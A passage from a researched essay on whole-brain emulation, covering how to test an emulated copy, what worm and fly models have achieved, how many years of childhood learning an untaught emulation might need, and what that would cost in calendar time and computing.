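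An emulation could reproduce only some of the brain's ability to learn. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models from a completely static network, through short-term changes, to full plasticity, in which connections grow and disappear. A partly correct emulation could be harder to diagnose than a static one. If its synapses changed correctly during a lesson but the slower processes that preserve those changes were wrong, it would do well at first and forget the lesson within days.

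### If the rules are slightly wrong

Small errors in the update rules might affect an emulation much as a long course of drugs affects a person, though nobody has tested this analogy on an emulation. Some patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery still think and speak, but small chemical changes can affect learning and mood. Sedatives called benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, some common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and lack of sleep interferes with making new memories stable. A copy with slightly wrong rules might therefore be coherent and recognizably the engineer, yet learn at a different rate, react differently to setbacks and gradually develop a different personality.

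The analogy doesn't separate fast processes from slow ones cleanly enough. Benzodiazepines work by strengthening the fast inhibitory signals between neurons, so their effects also show that errors in signalling can do harm. Many people take antidepressants for years and do their jobs well, so a similar change might not delay when the copy could start work, even if the engineer's family noticed it at once. The untaught emulation is at greater risk because it relies on its update rules to learn everything, and a small error in them could build up over 23 subjective years.

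### Testing the copy and telling it the news

Once the copy can sense and move, the makers need to check whether it acts as the engineer did. Even she wouldn't answer the same questions in exactly the same words twice, so they could test her two times, a few weeks apart, before the scan. If the copy's answers differ from hers no more than her two sets differ from each other, the match is as close as they can reasonably expect. Sandberg and Bostrom's most demanding version of the test is a personalized Turing test, in which people who know the original can't tell whose responses they are reading.

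A failed conversation with an emulation won't show which of many steps went wrong, so its makers should test the steps separately first. Sandberg and Bostrom describe growing an artificial network in software, cutting it into virtual slices, and checking whether the reconstruction program recovers the original network. They also suggest running the same piece of brain at several levels of detail to find out which details affect behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field still has no standard criteria. They want tests of how well a model predicts neural activity, how it behaves in a body, and how it responds to deliberate disturbances.

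Prediction alone is difficult even for a worm. One team trained several kinds of artificial network on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the trend in the results continued, predicting the full test period of about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. An emulation might do better, because these networks didn't use the worm's wiring. But the engineer's employer would want some assurance about how the engineer will perform next month. Checking whether a lesson lasts a month takes a subjective month, or six calendar days at a speed factor of 5. If the test fails, developers would have to repair the model and run the test again.

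The copy also has to catch up, because its knowledge stops at the scan. If three years went by before the first run, it would have missed changes to building regulations and design software, and wouldn't know that its manager had left. Catching up should take far less than three years, since much of what it missed would no longer matter. People who return from long leave are perhaps the best comparison, and weeks seems a reasonable guess for an engineer. Somebody would also have to explain to the copy that it is a copy and, if the scan destroyed the brain, that the original is dead. Nobody knows how long it would need to absorb that.

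### What worm and fly models have achieved

*C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer-driven project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that can make basic crawling movements. Zanichelli and colleagues note that signals run from the simulated worm's neurons to its body but not back, and that learning remains a future goal. The modellers also lacked electrical measurements for most of the worm's ion channels and had to infer many settings from other species.

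BAAIWorm, released in 2024, simulates a worm's brain, body and surroundings in a closed loop. Its 136 model neurons control a body with 96 muscles, and it moves in a realistic zigzag as it follows a chemical trail. Its connections stay fixed, so it can't learn, whereas a real worm learns which smells go with food. Its behaviour comes partly from the wiring diagram and partly from tuning. An optimization program adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, and the team checked only five representative neurons against electrical measurements of single cells. Removing the synapses or the neurons' branches impaired forward movement, so the movement depended partly on the network's structure.

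The wiring diagram was therefore 38 years old before a model based on it could do this much. For most of those years nobody could record the activity needed to tune such a model, so the delay isn't a measure of start-up time. It is still a reason to doubt that behaviour would follow soon after a scan.

An adult fruit fly's brain has roughly 140,000 neurons, far more than a worm's. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the whole adult brain successfully predict how neurons respond in circuits for feeding and grooming. In 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly walking in search of banana and stopping to groom. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the brain model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and the body runs in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. Human Progress'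 *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* describes the behaviours as "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest, calling the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and a first step.

Independent commentators were sceptical, and one response was titled *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could drive a digital fly's body. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* presents this hybrid as a warning about using deep learning to model biology. If a training program can adjust enough settings, it may get a body to move even with the wrong animal's wiring, so a convincing walk is poor evidence that the wiring was right.

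The hybrid doesn't prove that Eon's fly works the same way, but there is a separate reason to doubt that brain wiring alone produces its movements. Circuits in a fly's ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord, control its legs. The cord has about 33,000 neurons, and Eon built on a connectome of the brain that doesn't include it. The brain model might determine when the fly walks or grooms, but something else has to produce the leg movements. The whole-brain model Eon built on also has fixed connections, so the fly can't learn unless Eon added rules for changing them.

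Shuffling the connections is a better test than watching the video. Minnick's fly, whose wiring included the nerve cord, passed this test because it found far fewer smells after the shuffle. But its ability to learn came from a rule the researchers added, as in Asis's model. None of these projects got its update rules from a scan, and the makers of a human emulation will probably also have to get them elsewhere.

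### How long to allow, and what to watch for

If a team had already debugged its methods on earlier copies, the engineer might need only a few subjective weeks, mostly to practice and catch up on news. A generic spinal cord could add months, and an unfamiliar body could add a year or two if Newman's remark is about right. Two subjective years of practice would take about five calendar months in a simulated body at a speed factor of 5, but the full two years with a robot arm that moved at its ordinary pace. The first copy would probably take longer than any of these estimates, because its makers would be debugging the method along with the copy. They shouldn't have to repeat all of that work for the next person, since people probably differ more in their wiring than in their update rules.

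Several of these faults look alike from outside, so the makers need to know which signs to look for.

| Failure | Sign | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation and inhibition are out of balance | Activity spreads as in a seizure, or dies away | Adjust the strength of inhibitory synapses and restart |
| The body doesn't match the brain | The copy reasons well but can't stand or reach | Allow practice, and check the body's connections if weeks bring no improvement |
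| The senses supply too little | A good start, then confusion within a few subjective days | Return to an earlier state and provide richer input |
| The emulation is frozen | It talks sensibly but can't recall the conversation an hour later | Check whether any synapses have changed strength |
| The slow update rules are wrong | It learns a lesson on Monday and has lost it by Friday | Compare synapses after the lesson and after sleep |
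| The update rules are slightly wrong | Mood, habits or rate of learning drift away from the records made before the scan | Vary one chemical setting at a time from the same saved state |
| Added software produces the behaviour | Shuffling the brain's connections makes little difference | Remove or simplify the added software and test again |
| The copy is out of date | Its mistakes concern only events since the scan | Tell it the news and leave the model alone |

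## Estimate how much experience and teaching an untaught brain needs

A good copy of the engineer may be ready for work within weeks of running properly, but an untaught emulation starts as a baby. Nobody has raised one, so any estimate of how long its education would take has to start from human childhood, the only observed case of a human brain going from birth to competence.

### Childhood in hours and words

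Based on typical sleep times for each age, a person is awake for roughly 90,000 hours in their first eighteen years. This is less than the 105,000 or so hours that 16 waking hours a day would give, because babies and small children sleep more. An emulation probably can't skip sleep, because it may need it to make its memories last, so eighteen subjective years of childhood include the time asleep.

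A school that teaches for 1,000 hours a year over 13 years provides 13,000 hours of lessons, about an eighth of the 105,000. Children learn to walk, talk, handle objects and get on with other people mostly in the remaining hours, and nobody knows how many of those they need.

Speech is easier to count, and researchers have done so by fitting young children in American homes with small recorders and using software to estimate how many adult words were spoken near them. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, take the range to be 2 to 7 million words a year. If that rate continued to age 18, the total would be 36 to 126 million words. The midpoint, 4.5 million a year, is about 12,000 words a day, which one person could say in 80 minutes.

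The recordings cover only the first few years, so the total to age 18 is an extrapolation. It also leaves out reading. The research institute Epoch AI quotes an estimate that people read ordinary material at three to four words a second. An hour of reading a day would add about 4.6 million words a year, roughly as many as a young child hears in a year.

Training for a job follows childhood or overlaps with it. The engineer needed five years, from 18 to 23. An American surgeon who starts university at 18 spends four years there, four in medical school and at least five in hospital training, finishing at 31 or later. Some demanding skills take fewer hours than these ages suggest. In a 1993 study of violin students in Berlin, Anders Ericsson and colleagues found that the best had practised for about 7,400 hours by age 18, by the students' own recollection. That is 7% of the waking hours in a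 childhood, though these students could already hear, move their fingers and understand a teacher.

### Thirty years, or fifteen

The best-known published figure is 30 years. It comes from a 2020 draft report in which Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast when AI would affect the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her guesses for the computation needed to train such an AI, the "lifetime anchor", was the amount a human brain performs between birth and adulthood.

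According to Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Cotra's 30 years is roughly human adulthood and rounds to a billion seconds. A billion seconds is 31.7 years, which is presumably why Epoch AI's summary gives the age as 32. Cotra didn't get the figure by measuring how long people take to learn anything, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later look back at her forecast, calls her anchors "intuitively compelling guesses".

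Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast, but mostly for reasons that concern artificial neural networks and apply much less to an emulation. She doubted that artificial networks would learn as efficiently as a brain, but an emulation would learn as a brain does because it copies one. She also thought that if a lifetime's worth of computation were enough, some company would already have paid for it, but no company could have trained an emulation before anyone knew how to build one.

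Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks 30 years is far too long. He points out that the smartest 15-year-olds are much better than most adults at programming and other things, and that they didn't spend every minute of that time learning efficiently. He offers this as a bet rather than a finding, and expects it to change the estimate by less than a factor of ten.

His example is good evidence that a human brain can do valuable technical work after 15 years. It is weaker evidence about an emulation averaged from many brains, because there would be no particular reason to expect it to resemble the smartest 15-year-olds. Programming may also be unusually easy to learn young, because learners find out at once whether a program runs. An engineer who signs off a bridge needs to know how builders misread drawings, and she learns much of that by seeing it happen over time.

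These examples suggest three cases. The estimates are based on 16 waking hours a day and 2 to 7 million words a year for every year, not counting reading.

| Case | What the emulation has to match | Subjective years | Waking hours | Words heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | An able 15-year-old who programs well | 15 | 88,000 | 30 to 105 million |
| Middle | The engineer on her first day at work | 23 | 134,000 | 46 to 161 million |
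| High | Cotra's adult, or a surgeon near the end of training | 30 | 175,000 | 60 to 210 million |

The high case is twice the low one, a narrow range by the standards of AI forecasting. But all three cases assume that the emulation develops normally, which is much less certain than the number of years.

They also assume that a capable machine is one that already knows its job. In *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay about brain-like AI, Byrnes argues that general intelligence is the ability to figure out what one doesn't know. By that standard, an untaught emulation might count as capable at 15, before it had studied any engineering. An employer who needed an engineer would still have to wait for it to learn the job.

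### What genes supply and what experience supplies

A newborn's brain has some innate structure, and people disagree about how much. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from brain structure that evolution has encoded in the genome, and much less from clever learning methods. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents. Humans are an outlier, since they spend perhaps more time learning than any other animal.

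But the genome can't contain a list of the brain's connections. Zador assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of all 100 trillion connections would take 3.7 million billion bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits at two bits a letter. That is about 600,000 times too small, which Zador rounds up to at least a million. The genome must therefore hold rules for wiring a brain, and Zador thinks these rules build a scaffold that experience fills in. Young rats, for example, have an innate ability to make mental maps, and they begin to learn a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest.

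Byrnes instead proposes, in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (last revised in January 2026), that more than 90% of the human brain by volume is useless until it has learned something. This part includes the cortex, the striatum (deeper structures involved in choosing actions) and the cerebellum. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which make up most of the rest, work from birth and supply the innate behaviour.

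The learning parts begin without learned content, but they have innate learning rules, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each region learns, so this isn't the old idea of a blank slate. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* favourably describes Byrnes's division, in which a "steering" system trains a learning system.

Much of Zador's evidence also fits Byrnes's account. Zador mentions that mice react defensively to a shape looming overhead. Byrnes uses much the same example, and says the brainstem contains both the circuit that detects the approaching bird and the circuit that makes the mouse run. Byrnes criticizes Zador for treating the brain as a single thing and never considering that the cortex and the brainstem might differ in how much they learn.

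Byrnes's evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Some developmental researchers think the cortex has no control over a newborn's movements and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, and Byrnes finds it hard to believe that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify exactly what each one connects to. If those connections are random, the cells that receive their signals must learn what the signals mean before they can do anything useful. But many evolutionary psychologists think the cortex contains specialised innate modules. Experiments on babies rarely settle the matter, because even a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds by Byrnes's count, and could have learned a lot in that time.

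This dispute matters mainly if the makers leave out some of the brain's innate structure. A complete emulation would have whatever innate structure human children have, so the 15, 23 and 30 years already allow for it. But suppose the makers average a hundred brains and blur the fine wiring of the cortex. If Byrnes is right, they have lost little, because a baby's cortex has no useful fine wiring. If Zador is right, they may have removed some of the innate structure that learning depends on, in which case the estimates based on human childhood are too short. On both views, leaving out detail in the brainstem or hypothalamus is risky, because an emulated baby with no innate interest in faces and voices might never attend to its teachers.

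An experiment with small artificial networks gives some idea of how much missing structure might matter. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) built a "genome", a network of about 2,000 adjustable numbers, that generated the 600,000 connection strengths of a larger network. The larger network recognized 94% of handwritten digits before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. On a harder task with photographs, a similar method gave 76% accuracy at the start, compared with 89% after full training.

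This inheritance gave the photograph networks a head start but didn't make them learn faster afterwards. If brains worked the same way, missing innate structure would lengthen an emulation's childhood by a fixed period without slowing its learning. But the parallel is loose. Shuvaev and colleagues also found that a network learned a related task more easily when it inherited only the first layers, and the human scaffold for language may help in a similar way.

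Children can also manage without some of the teaching that adults assume they need. Byrnes cites Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children with no shared language created after they came together in schools in the late 1970s. Nobody taught them its grammar, but they had one another to talk to. Deaf children who grow up alone among hearing people usually develop much simpler systems of gesture. Other emulated children might therefore replace some of the teaching for an untaught emulation, but an emulation raised alone might have trouble with language however good its brain was.

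### When experience comes late

A sensitive period is a stretch of development when a particular kind of experience has an unusually strong effect. If an emulation has such periods, its makers can't always make up for a poor start by adding years later. Two human studies provide some of the best evidence.

Project Prakash, started by the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha, finds and treats blind children in India, many of whom were born with cataracts. In 2011 Richard Held, Sinha and colleagues reported on five patients aged 8 to 17, tested within about two days of surgery. Each patient looked at or felt an unfamiliar block, then tried to pick it out from a pair. They were right 92% of the time when they used sight for both steps, and 98% when they used touch for both. When they felt the block first and then had to find it by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, where guessing would give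 50%. The patients who took the test again did much better, in some cases within days.

So the link between sight and touch depends on experience, but a brain can form it quickly even many years late. A later Prakash study by Amy Kalia and colleagues looked at patients who had been blind for 8 to 17 years. After surgery, many became better at seeing faint patterns, some faster than infants normally do. The improvement didn't depend on their age at the operation.

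Missing a few months of experience at the start of life can impair other abilities for years. In 2001 Richard Le Grand and colleagues tested 14 people who had been born with cataracts in both eyes and had no patterned vision until they were treated at two to six months old. After at least nine years of sight, they were still worse than other people at telling faces apart by the spacing of the features.

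The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is a randomised trial, which makes its main result much firmer. The researchers recruited 136 children, aged about 6 to 31 months, from institutions in Bucharest. They randomly assigned half to foster families and half to the usual care. They also followed children who had always lived with their own families. In 2007 Charles Nelson and colleagues reported the average scores on standard tests of mental development, on which 100 is typical.

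| Group | At 42 months | At 54 months |
|---|---|---|
| Usual institutional care | 77 | 73 |
| Foster care | 86 | 81 |
| Always with their own families | 103 | 109 |

Because children were assigned to foster families at random, family care almost certainly caused the eight- or nine-point advantage. The foster children still scored far below those who had never lived in an institution. Foster children who moved before 18 months averaged 94 at the first test, while those who moved after 30 months averaged 80. Jennifer Windsor and colleagues found a similar pattern in language. Children who moved by 15 months caught up with typical children their age, while those who moved after 24 months did no better than children still in institutions.

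The evidence for a sensitive period is weaker than the evidence that foster care helped, because the researchers didn't randomise the age at which children moved. That depended on how old each child was when the project began. By 42 months of age, the children who moved earliest had spent at least two years with their new families, while those who moved latest had spent a year at most. Some of the difference between them may be due to how long they had good care rather than when it began.

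Neither study can show whether an emulation would have sensitive periods. The children's brains were changing with age while they waited for sight or for a family, and an emulation's brain will change that way only if its makers have modelled the changes. The children also had plenty of other experience. The Prakash patients could hear, touch and talk before surgery, so their results show what happens when a practised brain gains one sense, not when an entire brain starts late. The children in Bucharest went without affection, conversation and play all at once, so the trial can't separate their effects.

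Makers of an emulation might be able to keep a sensitive period open. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues used an enzyme to dissolve part of the mesh that surrounds some neurons in adult rats. When they then covered one eye, the visual cortex shifted its responses towards the other eye, which normally happens only in young animals. In software this might only require changing a setting. But brains may close these periods for a good reason, such as protecting what they have learned, and an emulation that kept an infant's settings might keep overwriting its own skills.

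### A brain that grows while it learns

Ordinary learning changes the strength of connections, but a child's brain also changes in size and structure. Soon after birth it has roughly a third of its adult volume, and by the second birthday it has more than 80%. Synapses multiply, and then many are lost in a process called pruning. Peter Huttenlocher's counts in preserved brains suggest that synapse density in the visual cortex peaks during the first year and falls by about 40% by late childhood. In the frontal cortex, which is important for planning, density peaks later and pruning continues into adolescence.

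Nerve fibres also gain an insulating layer called myelin, which can speed up their signals tenfold or more. In the frontal regions, myelin keeps forming into a person's twenties. It affects learning as well as speed, because some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fired first, often by no more than a few hundredths of a second. Over 10 centimetres, a signal takes a tenth of a second at 1 metre a second and a hundredth at 10 metres a second. A model that got the myelin wrong could therefore apply the right update rule and still strengthen the wrong synapses.

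Rising hormone levels during puberty change sleep, mood, and interest in other people. A laboratory that wanted a normal adult would have to supply these hormones at about the right subjective age, or accept the unknown effects of leaving them out. It could avoid nearly all this work by copying an adult brain instead of modelling an untaught newborn's.

An emulation averaged from adult donors would skip childhood brain development. It would start with an adult's fast nerve fibres, but also with an adult's smaller stock of synapses, thinned out by experience the emulation never had. An old argument holds that this would harm it. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict words in artificial sentences. It failed when it was given complex sentences from the outset, but succeeded when its memory was limited at first and then gradually extended, as a child's is. Six years later Douglas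 Rohde and David Plaut ran similar experiments and found that starting small didn't help, and sometimes made learning worse. It is still unclear whether an immature brain helps a child learn or is just an unavoidable stage of growth.

### Models trained on a child's share of data

A few computer experiments have tested how much anyone could learn from the data a child receives. In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, entrants trained language models on at most 100 million words, about what a child in a talkative household might hear by adolescence. On the competition's tests, which mostly covered grammar and sentence comprehension, the best entries outscored some models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants trained their models on simple text before harder text, but most gained little from doing so.

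In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues reported training a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child had worn on and off between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking life. In a test of 22 words, the model was given a word and four pictures and chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

These results suggest that the words a child hears while growing up contain enough information to learn most of a language's grammar, and that what a baby sees is enough to start matching words to objects. They don't show that the same data would produce an adult's abilities. The BabyLM entrants could also train on the same text many times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. And none of these models had to learn to walk, share, or recognize how other people feel.

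Language models do much worse in a comparison based on computation. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that these models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people. They did not measure this figure, but derived it by assuming that a future model of a certain size would match a human, then comparing the computation used to train it with Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime.

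They also suggest that human brains are "drastically undertrained". If the best balance between size and data is the same for brains as for AI systems, a brain would ideally learn from about 10,000 times more data than a lifetime provides. An emulation might then keep improving long after its thirtieth subjective year, but it wouldn't become competent any sooner.

### What could be left out

Some of childhood looks easy to cut. An emulation needn't lose time to colds, waiting for buses or summer holidays. If its simulated body stayed the same size, it wouldn't have to keep adjusting its movements to longer arms and legs.

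A fuller timetable would save more time. Suppose the emulation has an ordinary first five years, then takes lessons for six hours a day, every day, or about 2,190 hours a year. It would finish the 13,000 hours of school in six years instead of 13. If the engineer's professional training took 7,500 hours, that would take another 3.4 years, and the emulation would be ready for her job at a little over 14. This is close to the low case. The emulation wouldn't have to be brilliant, but its brain would have to be ready for university mathematics at 11. A few children are ready by that age, but they are exceptions. If most children have to wait for their brains to mature, more lessons a day won't help much unless the makers can also speed up that process.

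Cutting the first five years would be more dangerous. Byrnes expects that brain-like AI could learn nearly everything from online videos, books and virtual reality, with a little real-world practice at the end. He thinks it highly unlikely that such a system would need tens of thousands of hours of handling real objects and talking to people. He notes that people who have spent their lives in the real world quickly learn to get around in a virtual one. But those people are moving from rich experience to a simpler setting, and his proposal depends on transfer in the opposite direction.

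Babies also seem to learn poorly from recordings. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues gave nine-month-old American babies 12 short sessions with Mandarin speakers, about five hours in total. Afterwards these babies could distinguish Mandarin speech sounds that other American babies their age had trouble telling apart. Babies who got the same material on video or as sound alone showed no measurable learning. An older emulation could probably learn from films and books, as older children do, but in its first years it may need somebody to respond to it. A convincing simulated person might be enough, though nobody has tried raising a child that way.

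Nobody knows which hours of early play and conversation a child could do without, and the Bucharest results suggest that a wrong guess could reduce ability as well as waste time. A laboratory that cut out play to save a subjective year might not discover the harm until the emulation was ten.

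## Convert years of learning into calendar time and cost

A short formula converts an untaught emulation's education, say 18 subjective years of childhood, into calendar time. It is bookkeeping rather than a published result:

calendar time = C + n[(1 − r)S/k + rS]

C is the start-up time, S is the number of subjective years the emulation has to live through, and k is the speed factor. The real-time share, r, is the part of learning that can't be sped up because it needs people or physical objects. n is the number of attempts the makers need, one after another.

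If S is 18, r is 0.1 and the first attempt succeeds, then 1.8 of the 18 years must pass at the ordinary pace, and the other 16.2 can run as fast as the computer allows. Leaving out start-up time, a speed factor of 5 shortens those 16.2 years to 3.2 calendar years, for a total of 5.0. A factor of 80 shortens them to about ten weeks, for a total of 2.0 years, and even a faster computer can't bring the total below 1.8 years.

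Computer designers know this limit as Amdahl's law. The two parts of the wait are equal when k is (1 − r)/r, which is 9 in this example. A laboratory should mostly want a faster computer below that speed and a smaller real-time share above it. When k is 80, doubling the speed saves about five weeks, but halving the real-time share saves almost eleven months.

With r at 0.1 and a speed factor of 5, each subjective year takes 0.28 calendar years, so the engineer's 23 years would take 6.4 calendar years and Cotra's 30 would take 8.4.

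The formula applies only if the emulation runs at least as fast as a person. A slower emulation couldn't keep up with ordinary conversation, so even its live lessons would take longer than a person's.

### Speeds for very different machines

Published speeds range from a small fraction of human pace to hundreds of times faster, largely because they describe different machines.

Cotra's lifetime anchor is an amount of computing, so how long it takes depends on the speed of the computer. The anchor starts from Joe Carlsmith's median estimate that a computer would need about 10¹⁵ operations a second to match a brain. Multiplying that by the billion seconds in 30 years gives 10²⁴ operations, which Cotra thought would have cost about $10 million in 2019.

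In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes estimates how long this total would take to compute by comparing it with AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar's training used about 10²³ operations and lasted 14 days. Ten times as much computing at the same rate would take 140 days, so the machine would go through its 30 subjective years about 80 times as fast as real time. Byrnes adds that this works only if brain-like AI can spread its learning across chips as well as AlphaStar did.

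That condition is hard to meet. DeepMind says each AlphaStar agent got through up to 200 years of play in those 14 days, because many copies played at once and the program pooled what they learned. An emulated child has one stream of experience, unless somebody finds a way to pool several. The factor of 80 therefore isn't evidence that a single emulated brain could think 80 times faster than a person. Byrnes also claimed only that it was plausible, by which he meant a probability above 25%, that training would add less than five years to the arrival of such AI.

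In *Foom & Doom 1*, he later guesses that brain-like AI will go from a random start to adult ability in "maybe a couple weeks". He assumes a speed-up of 100 times or more from faster running, parallel learning and the removal of human inefficiencies. A speed-up of exactly 100 times would shorten 18 years to 66 days, and two weeks would require about 470 times. Part of the gain comes from a smaller S rather than a higher k, because the guess includes skipping things that human children waste time on.

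Byrnes expects researchers to do this with something like ten H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. He thinks training might take many months on a single consumer graphics chip. A reader replied that the first working versions would probably be far less efficient than a brain and would run on enormous clusters. If so, the estimate of a couple of weeks might apply to a mature technology rather than to the first versions.

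Brain-like AI could run on so little hardware because its programmers would understand what the brain's circuits do. Byrnes gives the example of 30 neurons wired to send a wave of activity round and round. A programmer who knows what the circuit is for can replace it with one line of code that calculates a sine wave. An emulation has to simulate all 30 neurons and their connections, because its makers copied the circuit without needing to know its purpose.

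The only measured speeds at human scale are very low. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a network of 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses running on 14,012 graphics chips. Each second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired seven times a second on average. A 2024 version is said to run at about 1/120 of real time. At either speed, each year of childhood would take at least 65 years to compute.

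| Machine | Speed factor | Kind of figure | Time for 18 subjective years, with no live lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified neurons at human scale, 2022 | 1/65 | Measurement | 1,170 years |
| Simplified neurons at human scale, 2024 | about 1/120 | Measurement | 2,160 years |
| Neuron-level emulation that can learn | about 5 | Rough calculation | 3.6 years |
| Brain-like AI, Byrnes in 2021 | about 80 | Extrapolation from AlphaStar | 82 days |
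| Brain-like AI, Byrnes in 2025 | 100 or more, from several sources | Guess | A couple of weeks |

Only the third row describes a future emulation, and the calculation behind it deserves a closer look.

### Why more chips don't buy much more speed

Simulating a brain is mostly a problem of storing synapses and moving messages. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) identifies memory size, memory access speed and communication between chips as the bottlenecks, rather than arithmetic. It also says that no technology of the time could run a realistic model of nearly the whole human brain faster than real time.

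Zanichelli and colleagues count about 170 trillion synapses in a human brain. If each needs 32 bytes of memory to record its strength, its connections and the variables that let it learn, the total is about 5.4 petabytes, or 5.4 million gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding it all would take nearly 70,000 chips. Storing some numbers less precisely and deleting the weakest synapses might reduce this to about 20,000 chips. With little or no deletion, 40,000 would be more realistic.

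Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after such deletions, and they look especially risky for an untaught emulation. A weak synapse may never matter in an adult, but in an infant, later learning might have strengthened it. Synapse density also peaks in childhood, so an emulation that followed normal development would need the most memory at that stage, when it still knew little.

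The number of operations matters less if the program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. A typical simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 steps for each second of brain time. Many neurons fire only a few times a second, so nearly all synapses receive no signal at any given step. Skipping those synapses might reduce the total number of operations by a factor of 10 to 50. An emulation might need 400,000 to a million chips without this reduction. Even with it, the emulation would need something like 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and 30 subjective years would take about 600 times Cotra's total.

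The time each step takes limits how fast the emulation can run. The chips must finish a step in 100 microseconds to run at real time, and in 20 microseconds to run at a speed factor of 5. With 20,000 chips, each one simulates about 4.3 million neurons, and the arithmetic for those neurons takes about 11 microseconds. At a factor of 5, that leaves about 9 microseconds for the synapses and for messages between chips. At a factor of 10, the whole step must finish in 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic alone.

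A richer laboratory could spread the brain over 40,000 chips, each handling half as many neurons. The arithmetic for each step would then take about 5.5 microseconds, and a speedup of 10 times might be possible if the messages were fast enough. Message delays limit further speedup. At 100 times, a step lasts one microsecond, which is roughly how long a message takes to reach another chip and come back. Programmers might ease this limit by sending messages less often, because real nerve signals can take several milliseconds to reach distant regions.

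Byrnes was more hopeful about communication. AI Impacts, a research group, had compared the brain's internal traffic with that of supercomputers and found that the best machines of 2015 were not quite fast enough to run a brain in real time. Byrnes pointed out that most nerve fibres are short. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain 13.5 millimetres across, most signals would begin and end on the same chip, and traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower than the comparison assumed. With 20,000 chips, the cubes would be 3.7 millimetres across, and probably about four times as many fibres would cross their boundaries. His argument therefore still largely holds for the amount of traffic, but each message would still be delayed.

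He also argued that silicon is about ten million times faster than neurons, so even a very inefficient program could run a brain at 100 times real time. A neuron-level emulation loses much of that advantage because each chip has to simulate millions of neurons.

The factor of 5 may be optimistic. The 2022 simulation used 14,012 chips, not many fewer than the 20,000 assumed here. It had simpler neurons and under a third as many synapses, yet it ran 325 times slower than the assumed emulation. Newer chips and less frequent firing would close some of the gap, but the rest would have to come from software that nobody has demonstrated at this scale. An emulation running in real time would need the full 18 years.

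### What one education would cost

At $2 per chip per hour, running an emulation on 20,000 chips costs about $40,000 an hour. Eighteen subjective years at a speed factor of 5 take 3.6 calendar years, or 31,600 hours, so the computing would cost about $1.3 billion. It would cost about $630 million with 10,000 chips and about $2.5 billion with 40,000. These figures exclude the scan, the staff and the simulated surroundings.

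Live lessons raise the cost because the laboratory needs all 20,000 chips to hold the brain in memory, however slowly it runs. An hour at the ordinary pace therefore costs as much as an hour at five times that pace. With a real-time share of 0.1, the education takes 5.0 years and costs about $1.8 billion. An hour of conversation with a human teacher costs $40,000 in computing, so the teacher's pay is negligible by comparison.

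Running the emulation faster doesn't necessarily cost more. If 40,000 chips really did allow a tenfold speedup, the hourly cost would double and the number of hours would halve, leaving the total at $1.3 billion. Running at real time for 18 years would cost $6.3 billion.

A large technology company could afford any of these sums if it expected a useful result. But each subjective hour costs $8,000 at a factor of 5, while a senior professional might charge $200. Educating an emulation just to get one more engineer makes no sense unless its makers can reuse that education many times. Cotra's $10 million is much lower because it covers far less computing, on the assumption that a brain's useful work takes only 10¹⁵ operations a second.

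### What has to happen at human speed

With a real-time share of 0.1, an 18-year upbringing includes 1.8 years of live experience, or about 15,800 hours. That is enough for 13,000 hours of ordinary schooling with a human teacher, plus 2,800 hours of handling real objects. The 0.1 figure is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true share. The next table gives the calendar years for an 18-year upbringing under several assumptions.

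| Real-time share | Speed factor 5 | Speed factor 80 | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 9.1 | 9.0 |

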